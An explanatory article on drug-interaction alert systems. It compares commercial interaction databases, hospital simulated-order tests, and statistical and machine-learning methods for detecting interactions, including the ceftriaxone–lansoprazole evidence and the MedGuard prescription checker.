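Comparisons of commercial databases show how much a hospital's alerts depend on which one it buys, but not which one is right. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared Micromedex, Lexicomp and the free website Drugs.com on 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates. Together, the databases listed 1,143 distinct interacting pairs. Only 107 (9.4%) appeared in all three, while 799 (69.9%) appeared in just one.

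The databases also graded those 107 shared pairs differently. They gave the same severity to 39. Micromedex rated 65 pairs as major, compared with 24 in Drugs.com and 17 in Lexicomp. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two raters, was 0.16 for severity and 0.06 for the recommended response. These examples come from the study's list:

| Drug pair | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
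|---|---|---|---|
| Atorvastatin (for cholesterol) and dabigatran (an anticoagulant) | Major: avoid | Minor: no action | Minor: no action |
| Amiodarone (for heart rhythm) and clopidogrel (which weakens platelets) | Major: avoid | Minor: no action | Moderate: monitor |
| Diclofenac (a painkiller) and rivaroxaban (an anticoagulant) | Major: monitor | Minor: monitor | Moderate: monitor |
| Digoxin (for the heart) and amiodarone | Major: reduce dose | Major: change therapy | Major: reduce dose |

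A hospital that displays only major interactions would interrupt doctors about the first pair if it used Micromedex, but not if it used Lexicomp. The three databases each grade the interaction between diclofenac and rivaroxaban differently, but all recommend monitoring. The disagreement therefore matters less to a doctor who reads the advice than to a hospital that filters alerts by severity. The researchers had to convert each database's categories to a common scale, which may have created some of the disagreement.

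These figures also show that when one database serves as the reference standard for another, the choice of standard determines which one appears inaccurate. If Micromedex's 65 major pairs were the standard, Lexicomp's sensitivity would be at most 26% (17 of 65), and it would appear to miss most major interactions. If Lexicomp's 17 were the standard, Micromedex's positive predictive value would be at most 26%, and most of its major pairs would appear to be false alarms.

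Studies of other patient groups and databases found similar conflicts. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* reports 1,684 drug pairs from three databases, of which 18.9% appeared in all three. The share of pairs rated severe was 37.4% in the reference work Stockley's and 0.9% in the Swiss database MediQ. MediQ rated as mild 110 pairs that Stockley's rated as severe. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* compares three databases used in Switzerland and reports that 13.2% of 2,496 interactions appeared in all three.

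Differences in scope explain some of the gaps. In *Similarity and Consistency Assessment of Three Major Online Drug-Drug Interaction Resources*, 78% of 121,351 pairs appeared in only one source, but the three sources had just 690 ingredients in common, and Micromedex alone covered 1,967. *Drug dosage modifications in 24 million in-patient prescriptions covering eight years* combined 15 lists and also found little overlap among more than 2.5 million pairs, but some of those lists covered only HIV or cancer drugs. A missing pair may therefore mean that nobody assessed it, but scope can't explain why two databases give the same pair opposite grades.

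### Tests with simulated orders

The hospital's settings, as well as the checker's database, determine which alerts appear, so some tests enter invented dangerous orders into the hospital's own system. The best-known test is run by the Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that publishes hospital safety ratings. According to *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, the test's designers based the orders on real incidents in which patients were seriously harmed or died.

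The Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) describe how hospitals test a computerised physician order entry (CPOE) system. Staff enter 9 to 13 fictional patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, into the live system or an exact copy. A prescriber who regularly orders drugs at the hospital then signs each test order, records any warning and cancels the order.

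In the practice version, an order for the antidepressant citalopram with the anti-nausea drug metoclopramide should produce a warning, and a warfarin order should prompt a blood test. An order for two common constipation remedies should produce no interaction warning. The hospital also gets credit if its system prevents a dangerous order, for example by rejecting an unsafe route of administration.

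The Leapfrog Group's pass mark is fairly low. Under *The Leapfrog Hospital Survey Scoring Algorithms* (2026), a hospital needs correct responses to at least 60% of test orders to reach the top category for decision support. To meet the full standard, it must also have prescribers enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders by computer. TechTarget reports that 66% of hospitals met the standard in 2018 and 90% in 2025. These pass rates don't show what share of dangerous orders the hospitals detected.

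The Leapfrog Group's *JAMA Paper Using Leapfrog Data Finds 33% of Medication Errors are Missed* (2020) reports that the typical hospital's detection score rose from 53.9% to 65.6% over ten years. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) gives separate rates by type of problem for 112 hospitals tested in 2017 and 2018. Their systems responded correctly to 98.1% of allergy orders and 77.5% of drug–drug interactions, but to only 52.4% of orders made unsafe by a laboratory result and 32.4% of those made unsafe by a diagnosis.

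A hospital's alert settings seem to affect accuracy more than the software does. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, tested the Medi-Span database with every alert switched on, and it scored 94%. The 358 hospitals that used it averaged 61.1% in 2017, 65.7% in 2018 and 68.8% in 2019. Their detection of drug–drug interactions fell from 78.0% in 2018 to 72.3% in 2019. The brand of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation between hospitals.

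More recent results also vary widely. Co and colleagues cite 2024 scores from two hospital groups, each of which used one record system and one drug database throughout. Scores ranged from 69% to 93% among the 17 hospitals in one group and from 26% to 89% among the 16 in the other. A hospital therefore can't rely on the vendor's result, or even on the result of another hospital in its own group.

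Hospitals' local changes sometimes improve on the original product. Medi-Span scored 50% on orders giving a drug by the wrong route, but the hospitals that used it averaged 95.3%. Co and colleagues note that many hospitals remove dangerous routes from the order menu, which prevents the error without an alert.

Simulated orders reveal little about false alerts. The Leapfrog test has one category for harmless combinations that should not produce a warning, such as the blood-pressure drugs hydrochlorothiazide and captopril, but the other seven cover dangerous orders. Most orders on a real ward are safe, so the score can't be converted into a positive predictive value. The Medi-Span results included no category for false alerts, so the 94% result doesn't show how many unnecessary warnings doctors would see with every alert switched on.

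The fictional patients also have complete, freshly entered records, so the test won't detect the false alerts and missed interactions that outdated medication lists cause on a ward. It doesn't count warnings that go only to a pharmacist, who may stop a dangerous order that the prescriber wasn't warned about. Hospitals record their own answers, and the Leapfrog Group cautions that the test is not a comprehensive audit.

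### How many false alerts is one missed interaction worth?

Co and colleagues argue that hospitals must turn on more types of decision support to make patients safer, and that vendors must make alerts more specific so that clinicians can tolerate the extra alerts. Two of the authors work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells Medi-Span, but the low detection rates are a reason to take the argument seriously.

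A hospital might raise its test score by warning about nearly everything. Bates and Classen (2019) found that hospitals whose systems wrongly displayed alerts for low-priority test orders scored about 3% higher overall. This is only an association, but it is consistent with some hospitals detecting more dangers simply because they display more alerts.

The dispute is easier to assess with numbers. The following settings are invented, and each applies to 10,000 pairs of which 100 need action:

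| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | Extra false alerts per extra correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 98% | 70 | 198 | – |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 90 | 990 | 40 |
| Broad | 95% | 80% | 95 | 1,980 | 198 |

The last column matters most. The broad setting produces about 21 false alerts for each correct one overall, but compared with the middle setting, it adds only five correct alerts and 990 false ones, or 198 false alerts for each additional correct one. A hospital that considers one missed interaction as bad as 99 false alerts should choose the middle setting. By the same reasoning, it should display an alert whenever the chance that an order needs action is above 1%.

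Supporters of broader alerts can reply that false alerts take little time to dismiss. If a doctor spends ten seconds on each, 198 of them take 33 minutes, which is a short time to spend preventing a serious bleed. Preventing one would take longer than that, however, because many missed interactions would not have led to a bleed.

The stronger objection is alert fatigue. Suppose doctors act on 80% of correct alerts at the middle setting, and so deal with 72 dangerous pairs. At the broad setting, they would have to act on at least 76% of correct alerts to do as well. If the extra alerts reduced their response rate to 70%, they would deal with only about 67 pairs, and patients would be less safe even though the checker was more sensitive. The right threshold therefore depends on how quickly doctors' response rate falls as the number of alerts grows, which a test of the software alone can't measure.

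A hospital can set different thresholds for different interactions, accepting many false alerts for a combination that may kill within hours and very few for one that causes mild nausea. It can also improve the rules by adding patient details. If a filter based on these details removed half the false alerts at the middle setting and none of the correct ones, the positive predictive value would rise from 8.3% to 15.4% with no loss of sensitivity. To find out whether the filter also removes correct alerts, the hospital's next expert review would have to include the orders whose alerts the filter removed.

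## How to tell whether an interaction found in data is real

Drug companies usually keep people who take several medicines out of their trials, so researchers discover some interactions only after many patients have taken both drugs. They search for interactions in side-effect reports and hospital records, and train models to predict them. These methods produce far more candidates than anyone could test in patients. Many are false, and a checker that warned about all of them would make its correct alerts hard to notice.

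### Counting reports of side effects

Regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from clinicians, patients and drug companies. Researchers can't tell from these reports how risky a drug is, because nobody reports the patients who took it without trouble. In disproportionality analysis, researchers instead check whether an event makes up an unusually large share of the reports that name a drug or a pair of drugs.

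These invented counts are for two drugs and one event, such as a serious bleed:

| Drugs named in the report | All reports | Reports of the event | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither drug | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Drug A only | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| Drug B only | 5,000 | 150 | 3% |
| Both drugs | 200 | 12 | 6% |

A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares the pair with all other reports:

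```
PRR = (12 / 200) / (10,350 / 1,015,000)
    = 6% / 1.02%
    = 5.9
```

*Multimodal AI predicts clinical outcomes of drug combinations from preclinical data* (2025) applies the usual criteria for a signal, including at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a statistical test for chance. The invented pair easily meets these criteria. But each drug also has a raised share of bleeds when patients take it alone, so the PRR doesn't show that the drugs interact.

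Finding an interaction requires an assumption about how often an adverse event would occur if the two drugs didn't interact. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (Noguchi, Tachi and Teramachi, 2019) describes two models for this. For example, an event might have a background rate of 1% and appear in 12 of the 200 reports that list both drugs. In an additive model, drug A adds one percentage point to the background rate and drug B adds two, which gives 4%, or 8 reports, so the 12 reports suggest an interaction. In a multiplicative model, drug A doubles the background rate and drug B triples it, which gives 6%, or exactly 12 reports, so there is no interaction. The counts can't show which model is right.

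Small numbers add to the uncertainty. One measure that Noguchi and colleagues review, omega, uses a nearly additive expectation (7.9 reports here) and adds half a report to both counts, so that a few chance reports can't produce a huge ratio:

```
omega = log2( (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5) )
      = log2( 12.5 / 8.4 )
      = 0.57
```

Researchers count this as a signal only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above zero. Here the lower end is about -0.25, so the pair gives no signal despite its PRR of 5.9. With four times as many reports of the pair and the same 6% share, the lower end would be about 0.18 and the pair would count as a signal. Strong interactions can be detected from fewer reports. Using a related measure, researchers detected the interaction between the allergy drug terfenadine and the antifungal ketoconazole from only five reports of ventricular fibrillation,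 a lethal heart rhythm.

### Why signals can be false, and why true ones can disappear

Confounding by illness is easy to see with diabetes drugs. Reports about them often mention high blood sugar, which is a symptom of the disease. Doctors tend to prescribe two diabetes drugs when one has failed, so high blood sugar may appear in a larger share of reports about the pair even if the drugs do not interact.

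Other drugs can create false associations in the same way. Medicines often taken with the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) became associated with heart attacks in the reports. An analysis of drug pairs has the same weakness if patients often take a third, harmful drug with both.

Publicity can create or hide a signal. In 2006, the FDA received more than 18,000 reports linking rofecoxib with heart attacks, probably because of heavy media coverage. Suppose a similar scandal about an unrelated drug added 30,000 bleeding reports to the invented table. The share of bleeds among all other reports would rise to 3.9%, and the pair's PRR would fall from 5.9 to 1.6, below the usual threshold.

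In a master's thesis, *Methodological Challenges in the Identification of Drug-Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting System*, Bai (2025) examined the HIV treatment lopinavir/ritonavir taken with the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, a combination known to damage muscle. Doctors had begun to use antivirals of this kind for COVID-19. During the pandemic, omega for the combination fell by 0.37 if the analysis included the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid and rose by 0.84 if it didn't. The drugs' effects on muscle presumably hadn't changed, so the changes in omega probably came from who took the drugs and what people reported.

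Clinicians also choose what to report. After a warning about a combination, they may be more likely to report an event in a patient taking both drugs, which makes the warning seem better supported. Leaving a drug off the form has the opposite effect. *Verification of the “Upward Variation in the Reporting Odds Ratio Scores”* notes that reports often omit the patient's other medicines, in which case the analysis may underestimate an interaction.

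The absence of a signal is hard to interpret. *Detection of Clinically Significant Drug-Drug Interactions in Fatal Torsades de Pointes* applied four methods to FDA reports of a dangerous heart rhythm. None found a signal for 38 interactions listed by both Drugs.com and Lexicomp. The paper presents this as support for the view that many such pairs are less dangerous than the lists imply. That is plausible, but missing reports could produce the same result.

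Simulations can show roughly how much hidden factors affect accuracy, because the researcher knows the right answers in advance. When *Performance of Apriori Algorithm for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions from Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (2025) added hidden factors that influenced both which drugs people took and which events they had, a standard measure of detection accuracy fell by about 15% for interactions and 30% for single drugs. The simulated data contained only 10 or 20 drugs, so these figures are a poor guide to the loss of accuracy in a database with thousands.

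### TWOSIDES and its millions of associations

TWOSIDES, a public database of drug pairs released in 2012, was an attempt to correct for confounding across a whole reporting system. Its developers began with about 1.85 million reports that the FDA received between 2004 and early 2009. They used propensity score matching to compare reports that named a drug with reports that didn't, pairing patients who seemed equally likely to take it.

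FDA reports leave out much of a patient's history, so the method's developers matched patients on the other drugs they took and their reasons for treatment. The developers expected these to reflect many of the missing details. For example, someone who takes a cholesterol drug is probably not young. In a test, they left age out of the matching, and for 76% of drugs the matched groups were still closer in age than the unmatched ones.

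The correction removed only 57% of a set of false associations caused by the patient's illness and 49% of those caused by other drugs.

*Data-driven prediction of adverse drug reactions induced by drug-drug interactions* reports that TWOSIDES has 868,221 significant associations between 59,220 drug pairs and 1,301 events, or about 15 events per pair, after the developers excluded events they could clearly attribute to one drug. They found another 3,782,910 associations in which the pair only had a higher score than either drug alone. *Modeling polypharmacy side effects with graph convolutional networks* (2018), which describes a well-known prediction model, used 4,651,131 associations, exactly the sum of the two groups. Nausea and low blood pressure were each listed for more than a third of the drug combinations.

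It is hard to believe that a third of drug combinations interact to cause nausea. Nausea is common among ill people who take several medicines, whether or not those medicines interact. Testing so many combinations also produces false positives by chance. The drug pairs and events in TWOSIDES form about 77 million possible combinations, so a test with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 3.9 million of them even if no interaction were real. Requiring a minimum number of reports would remove many of these, because most combinations never appear in a report.

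Some entries make no medical sense. *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* found road traffic accidents and sexually transmitted diseases among the listed effects of drug pairs. *Database of adverse events associated with drugs and drug combinations* repeats the more technical criticism that matching can discard so many reports that the remaining groups become less alike. It describes a rival database with far fewer associations, but the smaller total doesn't prove that the rival is more accurate, since a stricter method may also miss real interactions.

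The interactions in TWOSIDES were offered as hypotheses for further study, and some were checked against records from Stanford University Hospital, which supported 47 interactions between drug classes in two separate analyses. This is useful evidence, but hospital records share some of the confounding in the FDA reports, because patients who need two drugs tend to be sicker than patients who need one. The larger problem comes when other researchers treat the whole database as a list of established interactions.

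### What causal models add

A causal analysis uses a stricter definition, in which two drugs interact if at least some patients would have the event only when they take both. A high event rate among people taking both drugs doesn't meet this definition if each drug causes the event independently. Researchers using this approach narrow down the possible pairs, then adjust for the confounders in the records. They then calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain each result, and rank the pairs by that strength, from highest to lowest.

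This produces far fewer false positives than a search that ignores confounding. In *Propensity score‐adjusted three‐component mixture model for drug‐drug interaction data mining*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) take a related approach to FDA reports. They adjust for confounding and estimate what share of the results are false.

However, calculations can't supply unrecorded facts. If doctors choose a drug because a patient looks frail but don't record it, the model can only estimate how much frailty would matter. The strict definition may also exclude pairs that deserve an alert, such as two drugs that each cause bleeding.

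### Ceftriaxone with lansoprazole

Lorberbaum, Sampson and colleagues (2016) suggested in *Coupling data mining and laboratory experiments to discover drug interactions* that ceftriaxone and lansoprazole can disturb the heart's rhythm when used together. Ceftriaxone is an antibiotic that hospitals often use for pneumonia and urinary infections. Lansoprazole is a proton pump inhibitor (PPI), a type of drug that reduces stomach acid.

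The concern was the QT interval, the time on a heart tracing (ECG) from when the main chambers start to activate electrically until they have reset for the next beat. A long QT interval can lead to torsades de pointes, the dangerous rhythm in the FDA reports above. Doctors correct the interval for heart rate and call the result QTc.

The researchers first used an algorithm to search 1.8 million FDA reports, then examined 1.6 million ECGs from 380,000 patients at one centre, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. QTc averaged 12 milliseconds longer in men taking both drugs than in men taking either alone, and 9 milliseconds longer in women. A QTc above 500 milliseconds, which doctors consider clinically significant, was 4 to 7 percentage points more common with both drugs.

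In later experiments on cells, the two drugs together blocked the hERG channel at concentrations that occur in patients. This channel lets potassium leave heart cells so that they can reset after each beat, so blocking it is a plausible cause of the association.

The study also had a negative control, a comparison in which the researchers expected no effect. They replaced ceftriaxone with cefuroxime, a related antibiotic that had shown no sign of an interaction in the FDA reports. Lansoprazole with cefuroxime had no significant effect in the patients' records or in the cells. If the longer QT intervals had occurred only because of the kind of patient who takes lansoprazole and has an infection, they should have appeared with cefuroxime too. Doctors may give ceftriaxone to sicker patients, which could explain the difference in the patients' records but not the result in cells.

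#### The Ontario cohort

*Ceftriaxone and the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia, Cardiac Arrest, and Death* (Bai, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2023) looked for harm to patients by comparing lansoprazole with other proton pump inhibitors (PPIs) in 31,152 people who took a PPI during ceftriaxone treatment at 13 Ontario hospitals. Patients who took no PPI would have been a worse comparison group because they had fewer illnesses.

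The two groups still differed greatly before adjustment:

| | Lansoprazole (3,747 patients) | Other PPIs (27,405 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Came from a care home | 15.3% | 5.8% |
| In intensive care before taking both drugs | 9.3% | 1.9% |
| Admitted after inhaling food or fluid (aspiration) | 11.2% | 2.6% |
| Ventricular arrhythmia or cardiac arrest | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Died in hospital | 19.9% | 10.1% |

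The researchers weighted the patients so that the two groups matched on average in every recorded characteristic, including age, illnesses, other medicines and hospital. Arrhythmia or cardiac arrest was still 1.7 percentage points more common in the lansoprazole group (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.3), and death was 7.4 points more common (6.1 to 8.8). If the combination caused all of the first difference, about one in 59 patients taking both drugs would have an arrhythmia or cardiac arrest because of it.

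The gap in deaths is too large for the proposed mechanism to explain easily. Even if all the extra arrhythmias and arrests had been fatal, they would account for less than a quarter of the gap. Bai and colleagues concede that remaining confounding may explain some of it. Alternatively, staff may have failed to record some fatal arrhythmias, for instance in patients who had asked not to be resuscitated, but such omissions would have to be very common to account for the rest.

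The researchers assessed hidden confounding with an E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result entirely. The E-value for deaths was 2.6, meaning that a hidden factor would need to be about 2.6 times as common in the lansoprazole group and to multiply the risk of death by 2.6, beyond what the researchers had already adjusted for. They considered such a factor unlikely.

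But the recorded differences were at least that large. Before adjustment, patients in the lansoprazole group were 2.6 times as likely to come from a care home, 4.3 times as likely to have been admitted for aspiration and 4.9 times as likely to have been in intensive care. Difficulty swallowing could link these differences, since some forms of lansoprazole dissolve in the mouth. The researchers adjusted for admission for aspiration, but not for swallowing problems in general, frailty or decisions about resuscitation. Together, several such factors could plausibly explain much of the difference in deaths.

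The same factors may have inflated the difference in heart problems. Of the 126 events in the lansoprazole group, 118 were cardiac arrests, which can have many causes, and only 8 were ventricular arrhythmias. The database had no event times or ECGs. Results were similar when the researchers excluded patients who had started in intensive care and when they compared lansoprazole only with pantoprazole, another PPI. These checks make some explanations less likely, but they can't account for unrecorded frailty.

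#### Later evidence

Harada, Nakanishi and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Sudden Deaths Following the Co-administration of Ceftriaxone and Lansoprazole*, cite a study of a large Japanese hospital database that also found more ventricular arrhythmias and cardiac arrests with the combination. The study replicates the finding in another country, though Harada and colleagues note that its data also lacked ECGs and the day of each event.

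Their own evidence is weaker. Of 146 sudden deaths at one Tokyo hospital, three were in patients taking both drugs. All three patients were on dialysis for kidney failure, and none had a ventricular arrhythmia on the first tracing after collapse. As with other case reports, the number of patients who took both drugs safely is unknown.

*A Cautionary Tale of Combination Ceftriaxone and Lansoprazole* (2025) found no published reports of cardiac harm from the combination in children. It also found 335 admissions in ten years at one children's hospital in which patients received both drugs, too few to rule out a rare arrhythmia. *Real-world evaluation of ceftriaxone-related safety events* found no significant difference in QTc among patients on ceftriaxone and a PPI, but the PPI was pantoprazole, not lansoprazole, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier studies.

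The evidence that the combination lengthens the QT interval is fairly good, because it comes from both patients and cells and includes a negative control. An increase in dangerous arrhythmias is plausible but less certain. The Ontario figure for deaths is not a reliable estimate of the combination's effect.

### Models that predict interactions

Prediction models can assess drugs that few patients have taken together. Some use the drugs' molecular structures or the genes they act on, and others search published text. Many learn from TWOSIDES or DrugBank, a large drug database. *DDIAgents* (2026) still uses both as benchmarks, so errors in either can affect new models too.

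High scores on these benchmarks can be misleading because of data leakage, in which information from the test reaches the model during training. Suppose the training set pairs warfarin with ibuprofen and with naproxen, and the test set pairs it with diclofenac. The model hasn't seen that pair, but it has seen warfarin, and diclofenac resembles the other two painkillers. It can answer correctly by learning that warfarin interacts with many drugs. If a database editor listed the whole class of painkillers as interacting with warfarin, the model may only be reproducing that rule.

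A harder test keeps all pairs involving certain drugs out of the training data. *Emerging Drug Interaction Prediction Enabled by Flow-based Graph Neural Network* (2023) splits DrugBank and TWOSIDES this way, with separate tests for pairs in which one drug is absent from the training data and pairs in which both are. This kind of test is closer to what a hospital needs when a new medicine comes on the market.

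The other weakness is that drug pairs treated as safe may never have been studied. TWOSIDES lists only positive associations, so *Drug-Drug Adverse Effect Prediction with Graph Co-Attention* (2019) used random unlisted pairs as negative examples for testing. *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* found published evidence of interactions for some unlisted pairs to which its model gave a high probability of interaction. Tests can therefore count a correct prediction as an error, and a model trained on such pairs can learn to classify a dangerous combination as safe.

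#### What a sensitivity of 0.978 means

De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis (2025), in *LLMs for Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction*, gave language models the names, molecular structures and gene targets of two drugs and asked whether they interact. They fine-tuned (further trained) several models on 1,000 pairs from DrugBank. The tests contained equal numbers of listed and unlisted pairs. They report in the abstract that Phi-3.5, a small model, had a sensitivity of 0.978 and an accuracy of 0.919.

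These two figures were averaged in different ways. The sensitivity is a simple average over 13 external test sets, and the simple average for accuracy is 0.881. Weighting each set by its size gives an accuracy of 0.919 and a sensitivity of 0.985. The weighting matters because one set had only four pairs and another had 13,262.

In a balanced test, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so specificity is twice the accuracy minus the sensitivity. From that and a base rate of 1%, it is possible to work out the positive predictive value:

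| Phi-3.5 results | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Implied specificity | Positives that are correct at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 0.960 | 0.913 | 0.866 | 6.7% |
| External sets, simple average | 0.978 | 0.881 | 0.784 | 4.4% |
| External sets, weighted by size | 0.985 | 0.919 | 0.854 | 6.4% |

If only 1% of drug pairs interacted, more than nine in ten warnings would be false on any of these figures. An older statistical model that used only gene targets had lower average sensitivity on the external sets (0.925) but higher accuracy (0.918). At the same 1% base rate, about 9.5% of its warnings would be correct.

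All these percentages depend on labels taken from interaction lists, so some "false" positives may be real interactions. De Vito and colleagues removed pairs already in their DrugBank data from the external sets, but those sets still used DrugBank's pool of drugs. The language models' original training data may also have included many of the pairs. Newer models will probably score higher, but a higher score against the same labels wouldn't show that they predict harm to patients better.

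### Checks before a mined interaction triggers an alert

An editor or hospital could put a candidate through these checks before adding it to a checker:

1. **Compare it with the drugs' separate effects.** The event should be more frequent than both drugs' individual risks predict, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. If the risks merely add up, the alert should not claim that one drug changes the other's effect.
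2. **Choose similar patients.** Compare people taking the pair with people who take one of the drugs and a close alternative to the other. The records should show that the event happened after both drugs were in use.
3. **Repeat the analysis in independent data.** VUMC's *Study uses AI to cast light on harmful drug-drug interactions* (2024) describes a search of 160,321 articles at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that yielded 111 interactions, which the team then verified in the records of over 3.4 million patients. Data from a country with different prescribing habits are especially useful, because confounding there may differ.
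4. **Look for the effect where it shouldn't occur.** A similar drug pair with no known mechanism is one negative control. An event that neither drug could cause is another. If the same analysis finds harm in either case, confounding is a likely reason.
5. **Find a mechanism at normal doses.** Laboratory evidence counts for more if the drug concentrations match those in patients.
6. **Estimate the extra harm and the cost of avoiding it.** Prescribers need to know roughly how many patients the combination harms and what they could use instead.

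Few candidate interactions will pass every check, and how strong the evidence must be depends on what the alert recommends. For ceftriaxone with lansoprazole, Bai and colleagues advise stopping lansoprazole or switching to another PPI, which is easy for most patients. That could justify a passive note, even though the risk of arrhythmia is uncertain. The note shouldn't describe other PPIs as risk-free, because *A Cautionary Tale of Combination Ceftriaxone and Lansoprazole* cites a study of intensive-care patients that linked pantoprazole to longer QT intervals too. A hard stop on ceftriaxone would be much harder to justify when changing the PPI would be enough.

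## How a wrong correlation reaches a treatment decision

Some prescribing software learns from old records what doctors usually prescribe, rather than relying on a list of dangerous combinations. *Better medicine through machine learning* describes the method as anomaly detection, in which a model estimates how likely an order is for a particular kind of patient and flags it if the probability is very small. This can catch mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as a drug chosen by accident because its name resembles another. But the model can also flag a correct order because it is unusual, or miss a harmful one because doctors often prescribe it.

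A false or harmful association can travel from old records to a new patient in six steps:

1. Doctors' past prescriptions contain a bad habit or a misleading coincidence.
2. The model learns it as an association.
3. The software stays silent about an order that fits the association, or flags one that doesn't.
4. The doctor follows the advice or rejects it.
5. The order or the patient's record changes.
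6. Developers train the next version on the new records.

### How software decides that a pair is normal

In *A Probabilistic Model for Reducing Medication Errors*, Nguyen, Syed-Abdul and colleagues (2013) analysed 103.5 million outpatient prescriptions from Taiwan's national health insurance. For each pair of drugs, and for each drug and diagnosis, they calculated a ratio, Q, that compares how often the two appear together with how often they would by chance.

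Suppose there are 100,000 prescriptions, of which 2,000 contain drug A. Drug B appears in 10% of all prescriptions but in 30% of those containing drug A:

```
expected together = 2,000 x 10% = 200
observed together = 2,000 x 30% = 600

Q = 600 / 200 = 3
```

A Q of 1 means no association, and the model approves any pair with a higher Q as normal. The calculation doesn't use patient outcomes. Q can be high because doctors mistake a side effect of drug A for a new illness and treat it with drug B. Calcium channel blockers, for example, can make the ankles swell, and some doctors add a diuretic when they could change the first drug instead. Ten times as many prescriptions would give the same Q with less statistical uncertainty, because a larger sample reduces the effect of chance but not of a habit that doctors share.

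Now suppose that drug C is a better partner for drug A, but few doctors know this yet. Drug C also appears in 10% of all prescriptions, but in only 5% of those containing drug A, so its Q is 0.5. A checker that evaluated each pair separately would alert the doctor who prescribed drug C after reading the new evidence, but not the doctor who followed the old habit. New drugs and treatments for rare diseases are especially likely to trigger such false alerts. Nguyen and colleagues classed any pair with fewer than five joint appearances as uncommon, and suggested that hospitals add new drugs by hand.

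Their full model checks whole prescriptions. Every drug needs a Q above 1 with at least one diagnosis or other drug, every diagnosis needs a matching drug, and there must be at least as many such links as drugs. A prescription of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient with atrial fibrillation and a urinary infection would probably meet all three conditions because each drug has its own diagnosis, even if doctors rarely combine the two drugs. The model contains no information about interactions, so a hospital could use it alongside an interaction checker but not in place of one.

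Nguyen and colleagues also found a strong association between insulin and high blood pressure. Insulin doesn't treat high blood pressure, but many people with that condition also have diabetes. This kind of confounding, which also occurs in side-effect reports, could hide an error. If a doctor selected insulin by mistake for a patient with high blood pressure and no diabetes, the association would make the system less likely to flag the order. The researchers added a test of statistical significance, but experts did not agree with a larger share of the model's alerts. Such a test can only rule out chance, which was not the cause of this association.

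The model flagged 996 of 100,000 new prescriptions. Seven doctors and pharmacists then reviewed a sample of 400, including 146 that the model had flagged. They agreed with about 45% of its alerts and 97% of its approvals. If those rates held for all 100,000 prescriptions, the experts would have agreed with about 450 of the alerts and rejected roughly 3,300 of the 99,004 approved prescriptions. The model would then have caught about one in eight of the prescriptions that the experts considered inappropriate, though this estimate rests on few disagreements over approvals.

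Those figures come from a round in which the experts could see the Q values. When the Q values were hidden, the experts agreed with only 34% of the alerts. Seeing the Q values may have swayed the experts, or they may have noticed more problems on a second reading.

### MedGuard and the missing diagnoses

MedGuard, a commercial system from the Taiwanese company AESOP Technology, grew out of this method. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that takes its associations from 1.3 billion prescriptions written for 23 million people over five years. The associations form a list of approved pairs. MedGuard flags a drug if no diagnosis or other drug in the patient's record justifies it, and suggests diagnoses that would.

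In 2023, 44 doctors at a hospital in Taichung used MedGuard for 438,558 outpatient prescriptions. It flagged 10,006 of them (2.28%). Doctors accepted at least one suggestion for 56.55% of the flagged prescriptions, and 46.42% of the individual suggestions overall.

Doctors typically accepted a suggestion by importing the suggested diagnosis into the patient's record. For instance, all 92 accepted suggestions for the blood-pressure drug amlodipine added a diagnosis of high blood pressure. In most of these cases the drug was probably right and the record incomplete, so the alert improved the record without changing the treatment. But if the drug was wrong, the added diagnosis would make it look justified. The study didn't check whether patients had the diagnoses that doctors added, so the acceptance rate doesn't show which cases were which.

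Research on earlier versions gives a better idea of how rarely acceptance changed treatment. In *Clinical Usefulness of Drug-Disease Interaction Alerts from a Clinical Decision Support System*, Poly, Islam and Li list each department's responses to alerts at a Taipei hospital in January 2021. The rows add up to 643 accepted alerts, and doctors changed the drug after 72 of them (11%). Liu and colleagues cite another study in which 28.08% of accepted alerts led to a changed prescription.

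Some of MedGuard's wrong suggestions can be traced to its training data. Rheumatologists prescribe the acid reducer omeprazole to protect the stomachs of patients on steroids, but MedGuard suggested that these patients had reflux or ulcers. Surgeons prescribed colchicine for inflammation after operations, and it suggested gout. In psychiatry, it linked quetiapine mainly with illnesses treated with high doses, although doctors also prescribe low doses for insomnia and anxiety. The rheumatologists and surgeons in the study accepted none of its suggestions, so these mistakes did not affect treatment in their departments.

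If a hurried surgeon had accepted the suggestion, the patient's record would have contained a false diagnosis of gout. Another doctor might later have treated the patient for gout, or avoided a useful drug because of the diagnosis. Liu and colleagues give no example of this, but they couldn't have found one in their data.

Acceptance fell from 72% of flagged prescriptions early in the year to 51% at the end. Liu and colleagues suggest that doctors had learned to avoid obvious omissions, which left harder cases. Doctors may also have tired of the alerts, or those who joined later may have been more sceptical.

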